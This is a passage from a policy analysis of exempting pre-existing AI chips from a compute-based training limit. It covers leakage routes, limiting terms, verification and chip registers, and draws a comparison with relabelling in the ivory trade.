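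An exemption for a model might allow very little further training or almost any amount, depending on how the clause counts it. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the cut-off date. If the clause ignores that compute but applies the 10^24 FLOP limit to all later training, the company can add only 1% more. If the clause exempts all further training of the model, the company could use any chips and add 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It could also enlarge the model during that training, until the exempt original was only a small part of the result.

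A run in progress continues until its owner stops it. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP after a year, four times as much as after 90 days. If it had a maximum size or a closing date, an exemption for current runs would probably be the easiest of the five to contain.

### Three routes from capped developers to exempt chips

#### Renting exempt chips

A capped developer could rent exempt chips if the exemption followed the chip or the site. Developers already rent compute from competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre built by xAI with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. In 90 days, Colossus 1 alone could perform about 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

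The deal covers more than 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $4 million, and one of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.2 billion. Several AI developers could afford the larger run, so rental cost alone would not enforce the limit.

Renting could cause large leakage even if every exempt chip were already busy. Most of the world's AI chips serve users or do other work that a training limit would not restrict, and their owners can swap tasks between machines. Suppose a company has 100,000 exempt chips and 100,000 capped ones, and uses half of each group for large training runs. When the limit takes effect, it moves all its large runs to the exempt chips and all its other work to the capped ones. It trains as much as before without buying or renting any chips, so leakage is 100%. Two companies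 could make the same swap by renting from each other. In the leakage formula, this easy switching appears as a very large supply response from the exempt group.

Newer chips make the swap more attractive. In Epoch's model, as iXBT summarises it, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many demanding requests as the older H200, but its lead in raw computing speed is much smaller. An owner of both would therefore prefer to serve users with the new chips and train with the old ones. In a test with a real AI model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted performance, so its advantage may be smaller in practice.

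Drafters could forbid owners to rent exempt chips to anyone not already using them. This would stop capped newcomers from renting the chips, but owners could still change which of their own work runs on them. A complete ban on renting exempt chips would also treat incumbents very differently, because Google owns most of its chips and OpenAI does not.

#### Moving work to other countries

Exempt chips would be concentrated in a few countries. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At the same shares of the mid-2026 stock, the United States would have about 22 million exempt H100-equivalents and China about 3 million. Developers elsewhere could rent these chips remotely, so large training runs could move there without any chips crossing a border.

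Such renting is already hard to measure. A companion supply-side estimate from ChinaTalk puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies can access remotely. Its biggest sources of uncertainty are remote access and smuggling.

The imbalance could also make an exemption hard to negotiate, because exempting existing chips would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one. China might demand a larger allowance or time to catch up, and either would enlarge the exempt stock. Yet even 3 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 30 clusters like the one in the first calculation.

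#### Combining several exempt sites

A developer could also spread one training run over several exempt sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They think this is more likely once an agreement exists, because anyone breaking it would want to avoid a single conspicuous site.

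An exempt site with 5,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own, since it could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 16 times the limit. Spreading a training run across sites matters more if drafters exempt only small sites because they believe each can do little. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents have the same computing power as the 100,000-chip cluster. Even if slow connections between them halved their training speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

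### The effect and cost of four limiting terms

Drafters could keep an exemption but attach terms to it. To compare four of them, take an exempt site with 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owner uses every hour for large training runs. The owner replaces chips steadily, so computing power rises by a third each year with no increase in the site's power supply. The terms are:

- an end date after two years;
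- a freeze on yearly training at its level before the cut-off date, when the site used half its capacity for training;
- loss of the exemption if the owner installs newer chips, with 10% of the old ones failing each year;
- no exemption at all, so that runs on legacy chips count towards the limit like any others.

To estimate the cost to incumbents, we assume that an hour of unlimited training on one H100-equivalent is worth $1 more than the best use the law would otherwise allow. The $1 figure is invented, and the costs rise or fall in proportion to it. The largest run is the biggest training run the site could complete in 90 days at any point in the five years.

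| Term | Exempt training over five years (FLOP) | Largest run, as a multiple of 10^24 | Cost to the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiting term | 1.2 × 10^28 | 980 | None |
| End date after two years | 2.9 × 10^27 | 410 | $6.4 billion |
| Yearly use frozen at baseline | 3.2 × 10^27 | 630 | $6.3 billion |
| Exemption lost on upgrade | 5.2 × 10^27 | 310 | $4.9 billion |
| Legacy chips counted inside the cap | None | 1 | $8.4 billion |

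An end date removes about three-quarters of the exempt training but does not prevent runs in the first two years. This is a serious weakness in a limit meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because a single run could produce one. Incumbents mainly lose the growth they expected in later years. They could still recover their investment before the end date, and they would have strong reason to lobby for an extension.

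Freezing yearly use cuts the total by about as much, but the owner can still put a whole year's allowance into one run. A better baseline for a per-run limit would be the largest run the site had completed before the cut-off date. If that were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, later runs could be up to 50 times the limit. Incumbents that had trained only small models would lose the most. The baseline period would also have to end before the announcement.

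A freeze also prevents the heavier use that economists found at old power plants. Average power use at data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. An owner could therefore get at most about 25–65% more work from the same machines by running them constantly. Owners could increase training by much more if they switched chips to it from serving users. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so it could have doubled the compute for that work without buying any chips.

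Ending the exemption when the owner upgrades is the least burdensome of the four terms for the incumbent in this example, but it leaves the most exempt training. The table doesn't count the extra work the owner could have done with newer chips on the same power supply. An owner with several sites could avoid much of that loss by putting new chips elsewhere and leaving the exempt site unchanged. The rule would also need to distinguish repairs from upgrades, perhaps by letting owners replace a failed chip only with the same model or a slower one.

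Counting legacy chips inside the cap eliminates the overshoot if everyone complies. The incumbent loses the whole value of the exemption but keeps the chips, which it can still use to serve users and for training runs below the limit. The government could compensate the incumbent for that loss or, under a limit on total yearly training, give it free permits.

An exemption could combine a two-year end date, a ban on upgrades and a maximum run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would allow at most about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP of exempt training in total, though the largest run could still be 50 times the training limit.

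### Which inputs matter most

The training limit affects the results more than any other input. The next table starts from the first calculation (100,000 H100-equivalents, 90 days, 40% utilisation and a limit of 10^24 FLOP) and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Run as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| First calculation | 310 |
| Limit of 10^25 FLOP | 31 |
| Limit of 10^27 FLOP | 0.31 |
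| Cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents | 16 |
| Cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 4,400 |
| Run of one year | 1,300 |
| Rated speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 620 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 160 |

Exempt owners could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP by so wide a margin that no reasonable correction to chip speed or utilisation would change this result. The plans by Aguirre and by Miotti and co-authors set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. The exempt cluster would not reach that in 90 days, so the exemption would make no difference to its largest run. An owner would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents to reach it in that time, slightly more than Colossus 1 has.

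That is a high bar, but it will not stay high for long if exempt sites or operators can grow. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. xAI plans to expand its second site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A high limit therefore works much better if the exemption covers chips and forbids owners to combine them into larger clusters than if it covers sites or operators.

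If the limit applied to all training in a year, the size of the exempt stock and the length of the notice period would matter much more. The exemption would also matter less over time if chip production continued. At present growth rates, the mid-2026 stock would be about 40% of the world total by mid-2027 and 16% a year later. This declining share is the best numerical argument for exempting old chips, but it applies only to a limit on total annual training.

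The least certain input is how owners would divide exempt chips between training and other work, since that depends on profits and competition under a law that does not exist. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster used a tenth of its capacity for a single 90-day run, the run would still use 31 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 3% of a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

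## Verification: telling exempt compute from capped compute

An exemption makes a training limit harder to check as well as looser. Suppose inspectors find 5,000 AI chips in an undeclared warehouse. If every large cluster must be declared, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the discovery proves a violation. If chips from before the cut-off date are exempt and need no declaration, the owner can claim that all 5,000 are old, and the inspectors must prove that some are not. To do that, they need the history of individual chips, which they can't get from satellite images or electricity bills.

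Drafters can avoid much of this problem by exempting only registered chips. An unregistered chip would then be capped whatever its age, and an undeclared cluster would again be a violation. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, but it works only if the register is accurate.

### Three verification tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The table shows how an exemption for old chips would probably change each task, though these effects are inferences.

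| Task | What the exemption removes | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping monitored chips within the rules | Checks on how owners use exempt chips | Showing that a large training run used only exempt chips |
| Tracking new chips | Nothing | Keeping new chips out of the exempt stock as well as out of hidden sites |
| Finding existing chips | The need to bring old chips under monitoring, unless the law requires registration | Deciding whether a newly discovered cluster is legal |

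The exemption may save inspectors little work on the first task, because many owners will have both kinds of chip. If a site has 50,000 exempt chips and 50,000 capped ones, a large training run there is no longer a breach in itself, so inspectors have to establish which chips it used. The law could make this easier by requiring separate halls, networks and electricity meters for the two groups.

If the exemption covered sites or operators instead, a chip's age would not matter. Inspectors would have to establish where a run took place or which company it was for, and both are difficult when developers rent chips remotely.

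New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. If governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Under an exemption, production records would also be the best evidence of a chip's age.

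Koopmanschap and Barten found that published proposals focus on keeping monitored chips within the rules and pay less attention to the other two tasks. Exempting old chips would shift more of the work to those two tasks.

### How many existing chips governments could find

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If old chips were exempt without registration, the owner of almost any hidden cluster could claim that its chips were among that million.

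Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified the facilities that house 15% of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate in the previous section is much higher (44%, in 86 sites), perhaps because its catalogue has grown. Epoch searched public sources for large facilities, so a government with legal powers could presumably find many more.

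Smaller sites are harder to see from outside because they need less distinctive cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
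| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. Their evidence comes from one automated classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts, so the true detection limit could be anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be better at detecting data centres than open researchers are.

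The estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that, with active concealment, governments could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a site just below that range could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP about thirtyfold in 90 days.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, though they think searching may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. An exemption strengthens the case for tracking, because satellite images can show a building but not whether the chips inside are old or new.

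### A register of exempt chips

Scher and Thiergart propose a register of who owns each AI chip and where it is, which they think is feasible in less than a year. A register of exempt chips would also have to fix the membership of the exempt group. For each chip it would need:

- a serial number or other unique identifier;
- the model and date of manufacture, confirmed by the manufacturer;
- the owner and exact location;
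- a record of every sale, move and repair, and of the chip's eventual destruction.

The exemption would need a declaration deadline as well as a cut-off date. The cut-off date determines which chips are eligible and can be in the past, but the deadline must be in the future because owners need time to count their chips. Officials would have to reject late claims, even for eligible chips. Otherwise, smuggled or relabelled chips could be added to the exempt stock for years.

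Officials need to check transfers because a chip's exempt status could be worth more than the chip itself. The buyer and seller should both report a sale, and the exempt status should end when the chip fails. Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies document every transfer of a chip from the factory onwards. No central record of this kind exists for the millions of chips already sold, so officials would have to reconstruct those chips' histories from sales records.

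Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose an owner registers 10,000 old chips but has replaced 500 of them with newer ones. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the chance of missing every replacement is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the owner has replaced only 100, the chance is 37%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to reduce it to 5%. Inspectors can therefore detect large substitutions by checking a small share of the chips. They may miss small ones, but replacing 1% of the chips adds little to a site's computing capacity. The calculation assumes that nobody has copied an old chip's identifier onto a new one.

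### Old chips without built-in safeguards

Manufacturers could design future chips to report their location or block prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist tampering by a government were at least two years away. Some existing chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that could identify them remotely, but it is unclear whether a state possessing the chip could extract the key. Anyone who did could cause another device to be identified as that chip.

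An exemption for existing chips would therefore mostly cover chips that governments are least able to monitor remotely. One remedy is to add a sealed second processor to each old chip, similar to the module Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need temporary access to every chip, so governments would have to find the chips first. Legislators could make the retrofit a condition of the exemption.

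Until then, inspectors would have to rely on measurements outside the chip. Cameras and physical inspections can confirm that the registered chips are in place and that nobody has added others. Power meters can help show what the chips are doing. An inspector could review the code for a permitted task, record the power the chips draw while running it, and later check that their consumption still fits the pattern. If inspectors couldn't review the code first, an owner could disguise training as other work, perhaps by accepting a 20% loss of speed.

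Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest slow connections between groups of chips, which would require no access to code. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' text requests, but services that handle images or video would be affected more because they send more data. For sensitive cases, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but the owner would have to reveal its code there.

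If none of these methods is convincing, the last resort is to switch the chips off, as the draft treaty would require. Koopmanschap and Barten say it remains an open question whether outside measurements can cover every chip without built-in security.

Most of these methods establish whether chips are training a large model. Exempt chips are allowed to train one, so inspectors would mainly need to show that capped chips were not helping them. Inspectors could catch crude cases by comparing the reported training with the capacity of the registered chips. At the maximum speed Nvidia quotes for 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If their owner claims to have trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on them in that time, other chips must have done at least half the work. But that maximum is about five times what the previous section's assumptions imply for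 a real training run, so capped chips could do a great deal of work without being detected this way.

### Relabelling in the ivory trade

Ivory is the closest observed case of a ban on new supply that exempts old stock. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has banned almost all international commercial trade in African elephant ivory since 1990, but some countries still let owners sell older ivory domestically. Old and new ivory look much alike, so new ivory is easy to relabel as old.

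In 2018 the EU let people sell ivory from before 1947 freely, but required a government certificate to sell ivory acquired between 1947 and 1990. Investigators working with the campaign group Avaaz bought 109 pieces in ten European countries, all advertised as pre-1947 or with no stated age. Oxford University radiocarbon-dated the pieces. According to Earth League International's *Illegal Ivory Trade in Europe* (2018), 74.3% were on sale illegally and 19% came from elephants killed after the global ban.

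The investigators chose the pieces to cover different sellers, countries and prices, so these percentages do not describe the whole market. More than half of the pieces came from the period when a certificate would have made the sale legal, but Avaaz told Firstpost that none had one. The 19% from after the ban are the clearest cases of relabelling, though some of those sellers may have given no age at all.

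Dating tests on smuggled ivory show that an official inventory can fail to keep stockpiled goods out of illegal trade. Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, tested four large seizures from 2017–19. In three of them, the typical elephant had died less than three years earlier, so smugglers were mostly not using old stocks. The fourth, seized in Uganda, included tusks with markings from a government stockpile in Burundi that officials had inventoried and locked away in 1989. Nine of the 11 samples were more than 30 years old.

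Those nine elephants died between 1985 and 1988. CITES representatives who catalogued the Burundi stockpile in 1989 concluded that most of it was old, but much of it may have come from elephants killed only one to four years earlier. They probably accepted recent ivory as old, and the inventory then failed to keep it in storage. However, the inventory markings helped investigators identify the ivory's source decades later.

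In Japan, owners must register a whole tusk as pre-ban ivory before selling it, and the registration card must accompany the tusk at each sale, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *FAQ on Ivory* (2020). When somebody cuts up the tusk, the owner must return the card. The pieces don't need to be registered, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says that dealers certify these pieces themselves.

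Sakamoto (2022), in *Japanʼs Tireless Ivory Market*, argues that dealers exploited this gap when they expected a rule requiring them to register every whole tusk. He estimates that in the year to March 2017 they cut up 14.4 tons of unregistered tusks, 47% of all the tusks cut. He also believes some dealers reused the registration cards of tusks they had already consumed. Sakamoto runs a conservation group that wants Japan to close its ivory market, and he infers the dealers' motives mainly from the timing. But cutting fell sharply once the main dealers' deadline for registering their tusks had passed. An AI register would have a similar gap if it covered complete servers but not loose chips.

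Japan began to require carbon dating for new ivory registrations in July 2019, but National Geographic (2019) reported that about 170 tons of ivory already on the register did not need it. Sakamoto adds that dating shows when the elephant died, not when the owner acquired the tusk. A chip's date of manufacture has the same limitation if the exemption depends on who owned the chip, or which country it was in, on the cut-off date.

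The Japanese ministry argues that criminals have little reason to smuggle ivory into Japan because pre-ban ivory is plentiful there. That is plausible, but the legal stock may also supply illegal trade abroad. Sakamoto cites a count of at least 76 ivory shipments from Japan that other countries seized between 2018 and 2020.

#### The disputed effect of the 2008 sale

A study of one legal sale suggests that legal ivory can increase poaching. In 2008 CITES allowed China and Japan to buy 107 tons of stockpiled ivory from four southern African countries. In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) used records from monitoring sites in Africa and Asia to compare the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed before and after the announcement. They estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about 66% and smuggling out of Africa by about 71%. They argue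 that legal ivory gives smugglers cover and may make buying ivory more respectable, and that these effects can outweigh the illegal sales it displaces.

In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), CITES's technical advisers rejected the finding. They argued that poaching had been rising since 2006, that other events in 2008 could explain a change, and that the study should have given more weight to sites with more carcasses. Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016) that the advisers' approach, correctly applied, gave virtually identical results, and that none of the proposed alternative causes had jumped in 2008.

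Three other economists, Do, Levchenko and Ma, then reanalysed the data in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* They found the jump only at sites with few carcasses, although seven large sites accounted for over half of the recorded illegal killings. Reclassifying seven carcasses at the smallest sites made the jump statistically insignificant. Raw ivory prices in Africa and China did not change markedly in 2008 either.

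This reanalysis makes a worldwide jump in poaching doubtful, although poaching may have risen at small sites. Even if the jump was real, the study could not show whether it came from cover for smugglers or from higher demand, and only cover for smugglers has an obvious equivalent in exempt AI chips. The dating tests are better evidence of relabelling.

Chips should be harder to relabel as exempt than ivory. Each chip has an identifier, one of a few manufacturers knows when it was made, and a model launched after the cut-off date cannot be exempt. But a laboratory can date ivory without records, and if a government falsified chip production records, inspectors would probably have no equally independent way to tell older chips from newer ones of the same model.

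### Whether an exemption encourages owners to declare

An exemption could also make verification easier if it covers only old chips that are registered. Their owner would lose nothing by declaring them and would risk losing the exemption by not doing so. Under a limit that covers every chip, an owner who declares a cluster can no longer use it for large training runs, and so has a reason to hide it.

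Japanese owners' ivory registrations rose from under 20 tons a year to about 30 tons in 2018, followed by about 10 tons in the first half of 2019, according to The Japan Times (2019). Officials thought owners were rushing to register under the lax system before carbon dating began, so the surge may have included ivory that would have failed the test.

Businesses that depend on the exempt product seem the most willing to register. In a 2018 survey by TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade, every shop selling hanko (personal name seals, often made of ivory) had registered, but 31% of permanent shops apparently had not. AI companies that want to train large models would likewise have a strong reason to register their chips. Chip owners who only serve users would gain little from an exemption, so the law would have to require them to declare their chips.

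Japan's totals suggest that voluntary registration leaves much of an old stock undeclared. The ministry says that Japan has legally imported about 2,090 tons of ivory since 1981 and turned about 740 tons into products, which leaves roughly 1,350. At the end of 2020, registered tusks and pieces reported by dealers totaled 244 tons. The comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Much of the undeclared ivory may be lawful, because owners need not register tusks they do not intend to sell.

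An exemption may also give owners a reason to declare too many chips, including chips they have not yet received, whereas without one they gain by declaring too few. Inspectors would need to count chips at the deadline and reject any declared chips that the owner could not show them.

An exemption can improve compliance while also allowing more training above the limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 100 old clusters, each able to exceed the limit, and that owners would hide 10 of them without an exemption but only one with it. The exemption would then raise the number of clusters free to exceed the limit from 10 to 100, because the 99 declared clusters could do so legally.

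Such a bargain makes more sense if the exemption soon ends, because the government can then use the register to enforce the limit on everyone. But owners who foresee this may hesitate to declare. Governments could instead reward declaration with compensation and the right to keep serving users, as the draft treaty would, without allowing any large training runs. The reward matters most for the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch has not traced to a company, since the owners of the other 15.7 million would struggle to deny having them.
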